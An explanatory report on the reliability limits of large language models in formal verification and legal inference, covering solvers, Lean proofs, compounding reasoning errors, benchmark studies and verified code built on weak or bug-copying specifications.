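# Reliability limits of large language models in formal verification and legal inference, and the checks that careful use requires

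## Basic concepts: deduction, formal verification and legal inference

A large language model is a system trained to predict text. It can write an argument, a program, a legal brief or a mathematical proof, but the way it produces text does not guarantee that the result is valid. Mathematicians and programmers use these models for formal verification, which means proving by machine that a program or an argument satisfies a precisely stated property. Lawyers use them for legal inference, which means reasoning from statutes, contracts and earlier cases to a conclusion about particular facts. In both fields, the conclusion is supposed to follow from stated rules, and a single faulty step can invalidate it.

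That demand fits awkwardly with how developers train the models. According to *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training tries to minimize the average error on examples that resemble the training data, whereas deduction requires zero error on every well-formed input, a goal known as exact learning. A model that answers 999 of every 1,000 tax questions correctly has a tiny average error but fails this standard. Newer models no longer make many of the specific mistakes the paper lists, but a good average still doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be right, and small error rates compound over the steps of a long argument.

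### Entailment and validity

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are all true. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. Validity does not require the premises to be true, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logical Consequence*).

Suppose a programmer reasons that the function `larger` always returns the larger of its two inputs, that the inputs are 3 and 7, and that it will therefore return 7. The argument is valid. But if the programmer typed `<` where `>` belonged, the function returns 3. The argument is still valid, but its conclusion is false because its first premise is false.

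Suppose a sales contract lets the buyer cancel if the goods arrive more than ten days late. If the goods arrived twelve days late, the buyer may cancel. This inference is valid, but it can mislead if, for example, someone misread the delivery note and the goods were really nine days late. Invalid reasoning that reaches a true conclusion is easier to miss. Someone might argue that the buyer may cancel, and that lateness of more than ten days allows cancelling, so the goods must have been more than ten days late. This is invalid because the contract may allow cancelling for other reasons. It stays invalid even if the goods were in fact two weeks late, so a true conclusion doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was valid.

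There are two standard ways to make "cannot be false" precise. The first is to call an argument valid if it has no counterexample, meaning no situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. SMT solvers search for such counterexamples. The second is to call an argument valid if it has a proof, a chain of small steps that each follow a fixed rule, which a proof assistant can check.

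Many convincing arguments fail both tests as stated. Most people would conclude from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" that Peter is Greg's cousin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to distinguish what follows from a sentence's form from what follows from knowing what its words mean. A machine that works on form alone needs the added premise that a mother's brother's son is a cousin. People rarely write such premises down.

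### The parts of formal verification

Formal verification of software involves a specification, a program, a proof and a checker. The function `larger` is small enough to illustrate all four.

The specification is the precise statement of what the program must do. If the function takes *a* and *b* and returns *r*, the specification could require that *r* is at least *a*, that *r* is at least *b*, and that *r* equals one of the two. These requirements are postconditions, meaning that they must hold when the code finishes. Without the last one, a function that returned |*a*| + |*b*| would pass. The program is the code, which here returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b* and *b* otherwise. The proof shows that the postconditions hold in both branches. The checker is the software that reads the proof and accepts or rejects it. In pure mathematics there is usually no program, and the statement of the theorem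 takes the place of the specification.

The programmer Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, explains why this arrangement suits language models. Once the statement is right, in principle it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. A model's proof can be long, ugly and baffling, and the theorem still holds if the checker accepts it. Langley adds that the contents can matter in practice, because people have to repair proofs when the code changes and a very complicated proof can use up a checker's memory. Before models could write proofs, verification took people a great deal of work. The engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty times as many lines of proof as of C code.

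A proof assistant is software in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks the proofs mechanically. Lean is the most important one for this report. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

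Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that its definitions match what the author intended. A sample on Lean's home page defines a prime as a number *n* greater than 1 that no number strictly between 1 and *n* divides, and then proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. If the definition mistakenly said "at least 1", the number 1 would count as prime, and the theorem would become trivial because 1 divides everything. Lean would still accept the theorem, with its name and comment unchanged. This is why the mathematician Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, advises that experts still have to check what theorem the code really proves.

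A proof assistant has a small core, called the kernel, that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. Kernels can have bugs, so Lean now comes with four additional ones for rechecking proofs, as its creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The trusted base is everything, including the kernel, that has to work correctly for a verification result to mean what people take it to mean.

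### How a solver tests entailment

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The best known is Z3, which de Moura also created. An SMT solver can also check whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises if the user negates the conclusion first.

If the premises entail the conclusion, then no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. So the user gives the solver the premises together with the *negated* conclusion. If that set is impossible, the conclusion follows. For the sales contract the input comes to three lines:

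```
1.  if days_late > 10 then may_cancel      (the clause)
2.  days_late = 12                         (the fact)
3.  not may_cancel                         (the conclusion, negated)
```

Lines 1 and 2 together require `may_cancel` to be true, but line 3 requires it to be false. No assignment of values satisfies all three lines, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The buyer's right to cancel therefore follows from the clause and the fact.

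If the delay is 10 days instead of 12, the solver finds values that work, with `days_late` at 10 and `may_cancel` false. These values are a counterexample, so the conclusion that the buyer may cancel doesn't follow. This doesn't prove that the buyer may *not* cancel. To test that, the user has to run the opposite conclusion, which also fails, because the clause covers only delays of more than ten days and nothing in the input settles the other cases. Since neither conclusion follows, the proper response is to decline to answer.

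The test can also mislead when the premises contradict each other. Suppose another clause forbids the buyer to cancel under any circumstances. With the goods twelve days late, lines 1 and 2 contradict that clause, so the set is impossible whatever goes in line 3. The test would then certify that the buyer may cancel and, on a second run, that the buyer may not. A careful user first runs the premises alone to check that they can all be true together.

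The same test works on code. For the first branch of `larger`, the premises are *a* ≥ *b* and *r* = *a*, and the negated conclusion is that at least one postcondition fails. These statements can't all be true together, and neither can the matching set for the other branch. This proves that the function meets its specification, and nobody has to write the proof by hand. Langley reports that simple cases also work in F*, a programming language that passes such tasks to a solver, but that it is very easy to write something that leaves the solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will ever finish.

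The solver works only on the three lines, so a person or a language model must first translate the contract into them, and even a perfect solver can't make up for a bad translation. When a language model does the translation, it is called autoformalization.

### Legal inference

Law students often learn to set out a legal argument as issue, rule, application and conclusion. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use this scheme to sort the difficulties that a judge, or an AI system doing a judge's work, would face. They add that real legal argument is far more complicated than the scheme.

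Even finding the rule requires several choices. A constitution outranks an ordinary statute, and a statute outranks a decree. The version that counts is normally the one in force when the events happened, which may not be the current one. A special law, such as a consumer protection act, takes precedence over a general trade act, but one must first establish that the buyer is legally a consumer. Legislators also often save text by having one law borrow provisions from another "where applicable", so the reader must work out where those provisions apply.

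Then someone has to interpret the rule. Some terms are left open on purpose. A statute that asks for "reasonable" conduct, for example, leaves the court to decide what was reasonable. Other terms seem precise but still have more than one reading. In the sales contract, "ten days" could mean calendar days or working days. Twelve calendar days never contain more than ten working days, so on the second reading the buyer has no right to cancel. The solver's answer was correct for the formula it received, but that formula was already based on one of the two readings, and the choice between them was the only point on which the parties might go to court.

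Applying the rule requires facts, which must be established by evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses. Linna and Linna note that a judge must reach a judgment even when the law has a gap, and cannot simply declare the matter unclear. A court must find for one side even when a solver could show that neither side's conclusion follows.

In common law systems such as those of England and the United States, earlier decisions of higher courts can bind later ones. The binding part is the reasoning on which the decision rested (the *ratio decidendi*), not remarks the judge made along the way (*obiter dicta*), and judgments don't label which is which. A later court can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose a court once let a buyer cancel because flowers for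 a wedding came a day late. A seller who delivered bricks a day late would argue that the earlier decision depended on the wedding date, and that a day makes no difference to bricks. The seller would probably be right, but no formula determines in advance which differences matter.

Legal inference differs most sharply from deduction in how it handles exceptions. A deductive conclusion still follows when premises are added, but new information can often defeat a legal one. For example, the buyer may cancel because the goods were twelve days late, but not once we add that a strike had closed the port and that another clause excuses delays from strikes. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one interpretation, in which the conclusion holds in the most normal circumstances where the premises are true. Drafters could in theory write in every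 exception and make the rule fully deductive, but in practice contracts leave a good deal unstated.

So legal inference is partly deductive. Once a lawyer has chosen the rule, fixed the meaning of its terms, settled the facts and ruled out the exceptions, the last step is often as mechanical as the solver example. Most disputes are about the earlier steps. In 2025, Linna and Linna reviewed the main techniques for improving AI systems and concluded that these help with specific, narrow problems but not with tasks that require discretion and openly justified reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since then, but terms like "reasonable" are still open to interpretation.

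### What a machine can check

Once the statement of a theorem is fixed, anyone can run a checker on a proposed proof, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. People still have to judge whether the statement is the right one, but that often means reading one page of definitions, while the proof may run to thousands of pages.

No program can verify a legal conclusion the way a proof checker verifies a proof. The nearest equivalent is a higher court, which may be divided and may reverse its position in a later case. Software or a clerk can still check parts of a legal argument, such as whether a cited case exists, whether a quotation appears in it, whether a statute was in force on the relevant date, and whether a sum is right. These checks take little effort and catch errors. But a brief can pass all of them and still be wrong about the law, for instance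 by citing a real case for something the court never decided.

### Machine-checked AI proofs in December 2026

In mathematics, models now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, which is a simpler relative of the problems SMT solvers handle. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT in *n* variables needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm runs in time whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. The result came with a Lean proof,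 Anthropic released its own paper, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, and a proof checker can't determine whether that bound still refutes ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, since the weaker bound is enough. Szeider also found that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is therefore true but won't make practical solvers faster.

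The largest case so far came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. There is no paper for people to read, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four counts. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separate checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but as Torres observes, they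 don't explain why.

Most AI mathematics has not had that treatment. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that address 372 open problems. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) puts this at under a tenth of the problems that the model had received. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to what Lean code does and doesn't establish, reports that only about 45% of the manuscripts came with any. By mid-November nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on that code, and three of the manuscripts without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error.

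## Errors in long chains of reasoning

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. If a model wrote a proof of that length and averaged one error per million lines, its chance of making no errors would be about 1 in 24 million. Proofs this long are feasible because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. Most long arguments have no such checker.

### How errors multiply

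Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. The chance that all *n* steps are right is then *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, the model gets 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires *p* = 0.99^(1/100), which is about 99.99%, or one error in 10,000 steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest argument a model can complete at a given success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps.

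| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible argument ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains on short tests can hide very large gains on long tasks. The feasible length also depends heavily on the required success rate. In every row, the argument that a model completes half the time is about 69 times as long as the one it completes 99% of the time.

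### What the formula leaves out

Real errors aren't independent. A model might make no errors on nine arguments out of ten but get only 90% of the steps right on the tenth, perhaps because it concerns an unfamiliar area of law. This model would average 99% per step and complete a 100-step argument correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if its errors were independent. But the average doesn't show which arguments are the bad ones.

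Models also catch some of their own mistakes. If a model with 99% accuracy per step found and fixed nine errors in ten, its chance of completing 100 steps with no remaining error would rise from 37% to about 90%. To reach 99%, it would have to find and fix 99 errors in 100. Correcting errors does seem to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

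However, one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families of 2025 and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

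Sinha and colleagues studied why a model's accuracy falls over a long conversation by replacing its earlier answers with a chosen proportion of wrong ones and measuring its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy dropped even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone does some harm. It dropped further the more errors they planted, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. The largest models they tried, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct but still got worse when they contained errors.

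Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on did about as well when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without a thinking mode, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly. Deleting earlier turns is harder in a proof, because later steps need the earlier results.

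Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest list of words each model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step, the rate a 100-step argument needs. But addition is an easier test than proof, because a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups, while a step in a proof often can't begin until the previous one is finished.

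### Right answers with invalid steps

The formula gives the chance that every step is right. The chance that the *answer* is right is higher, since even a coin toss succeeds half the time on a true-or-false question. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a tool called MATP to find the faulty arguments among the right answers. It works in four stages:

1. The model under test receives some premises and a candidate conclusion. It reasons in plain English and then answers true or false.
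2. GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and every sentence of the reasoning into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "for all" and "there exists". It translates everything in one pass, so that the same idea is more likely to get the same symbol.
3. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, tests each step against the original premises. The step may follow from them, contradict them, or do neither.
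4. The tool collects the steps that do follow and asks Vampire whether those steps alone are enough to prove the correct answer.

The fourth stage is needed because a list of correct statements may fail to support the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues sort right answers into four classes. In T1, every step follows and the steps form a complete proof. T2 has a bad step, but the proof works without it. In T3, every step follows but the steps don't form a complete proof. T4 has bad steps and no proof.

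They ran the tool on 10,830 pieces of reasoning, produced by ten models that each answered 1,083 problems from three collections. PrOntoQA-OOD uses invented creatures ("every lorpus is a numpus"), ProofWriter uses simple sentences about people and animals, and FOLIO's problems are closer to everyday language. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and are now several generations old. Five were general models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and five were early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

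Zheng and colleagues chart the classes by model and dataset, and don't give an overall share of right answers with invalid steps. On the invented creatures, the general and reasoning models were right about equally often, but the quality of their arguments differed greatly. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses on this dataset were in T1. General models such as the small Llama 3.1 often gave the right answer without a valid proof. Even the reasoning models gave some incomplete or invalid arguments on the more difficult ProofWriter problems.

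GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to judge the statement "Fiona is not big" but instead proved that Anne is big, and its answer happened to be correct. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 reached a correct conclusion about a character named Sally by adding a fact that the premises didn't contain. Models also tended to answer "false" when unsure, which was sometimes correct. GPT-4o, by contrast, correctly derived that Bob is white and then gave the wrong final answer. Someone who graded only the answers would have passed the first two models and failed GPT-4o, and wouldn't have learned what went wrong in any of the three cases.

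MATP also makes errors, mostly in translation. After three attempts it couldn't process 1.04% of the PrOntoQA-OOD cases, 1.22% of the ProofWriter cases and 31.92% of the FOLIO cases. GPT-4o translated "either a plant or an animal" with an "or" that allows both, even though the instructions warned against this. Sometimes a translation error made a sound argument look faulty. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reasoned that Leo, a pet dog, is a pet and therefore an animal, but GPT-4o translated the step "a pet dog is a type of pet" as "every dog is a pet". Vampire correctly found that this did not follow from the premises, so MATP marked the argument down. FOLIO problems also rely on background knowledge that the premises leave out, like the missing premise that a mother's brother's son is a cousin. A step that MATP labels as unsupported may therefore be one that any reader would accept.

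The prover was still much better at checking steps than another language model. On a sample of steps labelled by hand, MATP's average scores on the three collections ranged from 84 to 94 out of 100, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 38 and 61 when asked directly whether each step was correct. But MATP discards a translation and tries again if Vampire's result for the conclusion disagrees with the known right answer. A lawyer or engineer who doesn't yet know the answer can't do this, so the results show how useful MATP is for testing models, but not how well it would work on a live case.

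### Restoring missing steps in a software proof

Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, looked for similar weaknesses in formal verification. They used Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust. The programmer supplies the code, the specification and some hints for the proof, and Verus hands the remaining work to the solver Z3. A verifier reports only pass or fail, so its result doesn't show whether a model that wrote the hints could have worked through the whole proof.

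Z3 can print its reasoning, but people can hardly read it. The printout for one short function was 10,003 lines long, and about 82% of it was trivial, such as statements that a thing equals itself. Xie and Wang therefore used language models to condense Z3's proofs of 150 programs into readable steps, and used Verus to confirm that the programs still passed. They then removed three kinds of blocks from these proofs: lemmas (small supporting theorems), loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats) and assertions about the program at a particular point. The resulting benchmark, VCoT-Bench, has 1,988 tasks in which models try to restore the missing blocks. The ten models tested were mostly from 2025 and early 2026, and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

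With 10% of the blocks missing, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 71.58% and the weakest, gpt-oss, scored 32.89%. With every block missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 17.22% and Qwen 3 in thinking mode to 0.66%. Scores dropped steeply until about 40% of the blocks were gone and then declined slowly. Xie and Wang think that by the 40% mark a model has lost the steps the argument depends on, so removing more blocks makes little difference.

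The 40% threshold is a bend in the curve, but models were already losing accuracy well before it. The mix of programs also changes along the curve, because a program with two blocks can lose only either half of its proof or all of it. The position of the gap mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69% when the missing steps came from the first third of the proof and 66% when they came from the last third, but only 46% when they came from the middle, where a step has to connect what came before with what comes after.

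These scores measure how well a model restores missing steps, not how often it can get a program verified. Xie and Wang used Verus only to check the syntax of the restored steps. GPT-5 mini judged whether the steps meant the same as the missing ones, and its verdicts matched the researchers' 92.7% of the time. A restoration earned half a point if only its meaning was right and a quarter of a point if only its syntax was right. A model that found a different valid proof could lose points. The models also couldn't run Verus, read the error message and try again, although Xie and Wang relied on that loop to build the benchmark. In a trial on 20 programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed four rounds of repair on average and GPT-5.2 needed 13.

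Qwen 3 generally scored lower with thinking switched on than with it off, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro overall. Xie and Wang read Qwen's failed attempts and found two patterns. Often the model began with a sensible plan, but as the reasoning went on it added unnecessary conditions or slightly changed the statement it had to prove. In other cases it invented a lemma that doesn't exist in Verus and built the following steps on it. Sinha and colleagues had found that thinking protected Qwen 3 from errors in its earlier answers, but it evidently did not prevent errors within a single long chain of reasoning.

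The evidence that thinking itself does harm is weak. The two Gemini models differ in other ways besides how much they reason, so the only clean comparison is of one small model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, with thinking on and off. Much of its loss in performance with thinking on came from syntax errors. On assertions and lemmas, it restored the right meaning slightly more often with thinking on, but made more errors in Verus's notation. A user who can run the verifier will be able to detect those notation errors.

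### Why success half the time is too low a standard

Models have improved quickly since these studies. The best-known measure of this progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do each task against the clock, the model attempts it six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original plot. It also reports that METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are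 improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is much more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried.

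Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The arithmetic above suggests that if a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, a 12-hour horizon at 50%, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, would shrink 69-fold, to roughly 10 minutes at 99%. This estimate is probably too high, since the same calculation predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5 at 80%, compared with the measured 25. Cutting the work into smaller pieces may not help either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems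 and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for these systems than tasks that take 2. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, so the 99% horizon should also grow quickly, but from a much lower starting point.

A 50% success rate is enough for some work. If a proof checker can recognize a correct result, a model that succeeds half the time on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, and the failures waste only computing time. In practice, attempts at the same task are not fully independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repetition would have helped only with the last group.

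Without a checker, a lawyer who receives seven drafts of a brief, about half of them sound, has to read them all closely to find out which ones are. METR's horizons are also a poor guide to how many drafts would be sound, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assessed the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In its November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

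## Verified code with weak specifications

In software, a checker can pick out the correct results, and models now write the necessary proofs cheaply. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for 1,007 programming-contest problems. In about 35 hours, it proved in Lean that every program met its specification, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Five months earlier, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, found that no model could prove more than about 14% of these problems with the verifier Verus. Their models had only one attempt, while Opus 5.5 could test and revise its drafts, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

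These proofs show only that the code meets the specification. If the specification is wrong, a verifier can work correctly and still accept a program that does the wrong thing. Experts had reviewed the specifications for the contest problems, but users usually start from a description in ordinary language, and the model often writes the specification too. In the May study, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57%.

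### How a wrong program passes

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A method, or piece of code, can have `requires` clauses, which state what must be true of its inputs, and `ensures` clauses, which state what must be true when it finishes (its postconditions). *AxDafny* (2026) gives the example of a method that adds the numbers from 0 to *n*, with the postcondition `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`. Dafny accepts the method only if it can prove that the result always equals that formula.

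Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the task of returning the largest number in a list. In Dafny, their first example looks roughly like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result in nums && forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The predicate at the top is a good definition of a maximum. It requires the result to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger. But the method has no `ensures` clause, so nothing connects it to the predicate. The method passes Dafny's other checks, such as whether it finishes, so Dafny accepts it even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

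In the second example the method does have a postcondition:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny now has a postcondition to prove, but it is far too weak. It only requires that the result not be negative, so Dafny accepts the method even though it still returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. A reader who sees only the name `MaxCorrect` has no reason to suspect a problem. Dafny would reject the second method if it were combined with the first predicate, because 0 isn't in the list.

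A specification can also be wrong in its preconditions, or by being too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there. A postcondition that omits the word "first" would accept code that returns any of the three positions of 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], even though only the first is correct. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before would exclude this list, so the proof wouldn't cover lists with repeated numbers, and code that fails on them could also pass.

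Specifications that demand too much of the code are easier to notice than weak ones. If the postcondition forbids −1, or the precondition allows unsorted lists, correct code fails verification and somebody has to find out why.

### What "verified" can mean

Vempaty and colleagues propose three tests for a verified program: whether the verifier accepted it, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. The first version of `Max` passes only the first test. The second version also passes the second, because its postcondition names `MaxCorrect`, but fails the third.

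The researchers wrote a small program to answer the second question automatically. It looks for at least one `ensures` clause that names a predicate or function from the separate specification file, and takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. They built it after auditing their own code-writing system, where about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted lacked such a reference.

Vempaty and colleagues then applied it to a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every problem in three collections of Python exercises.

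| Collection | Programs attempted | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, almost every program passed the verifier, but about 95% of those that passed had no postcondition. For these programs, verification showed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

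The prompt largely explains this, because it never asked for postconditions and the example it gave the model to imitate had none. The example instead listed test cases in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, not the pipeline. They also warn that a program can fail their reference test and still have a good specification, because a postcondition such as `r == 2 * x`, written directly into the method, is meaningful but names no predicate. The 5.3% is therefore a firmer upper limit on the share of programs with a useful specification than the 1.9%, which is not an estimate of that share.

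On HumanEval, 93% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests. The LiveCodeBench problems are harder. Dafny still accepted 92% of the attempts there, close to its rate on HumanEval, but about 38% of the accepted programs that could be tested gave wrong answers.

In the second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Rust. It rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On the MBPP-Rust collection, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, 124 of which (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications are the most obvious explanation, but the translation into Rust or the tests themselves could also be at fault, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

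A verified program can pass its tests and still have a poor specification. Vempaty and colleagues checked the preconditions and postconditions of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them, about 41%, passed this check. The proofs of the others didn't establish what a user would think they established.

### Specifications that copy the bug

A model that writes the code and the specification together can make the same mistake in both. A related problem arises when a model writes a specification for existing code that may contain a bug. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 903 gave wrong answers. They showed GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro the problem description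 and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against that specification.

A good specification should make a faulty program fail verification. The three models wrote 1,730 usable specifications for faulty programs, and 185 of them (11%) produced false positives, in which the verifier certified a program known to be wrong. Wang and colleagues classify 111 of these as "misled", meaning that the specification described what the faulty code did instead of what the problem required. The other 74 specifications were too weak to reveal the bug. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 of 33 false positives were misled.

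The total of 185 comes directly from the verifier, but the division into misled and weak is less certain. Wang and colleagues assigned these labels automatically by running each specification on up to 40 test cases and counting the wrong answers it accepted and the right answers it rejected. The labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

The false positives were concentrated in the simplest programs. When the code had no branches or loops, 29% of the usable specifications passed, compared with about 1% when it had nested loops. The lower rate was mainly because Frama-C could hardly ever complete a proof for programs with nested loops, whether they were right or wrong, so failure was weak evidence that a specification was good. Only a quarter of the 2,709 attempts on faulty programs produced a specification that failed for the right reason. The true share may be somewhat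 higher, since 42% of GPT-5.5's usable specifications were too complicated for the researchers' method to classify.

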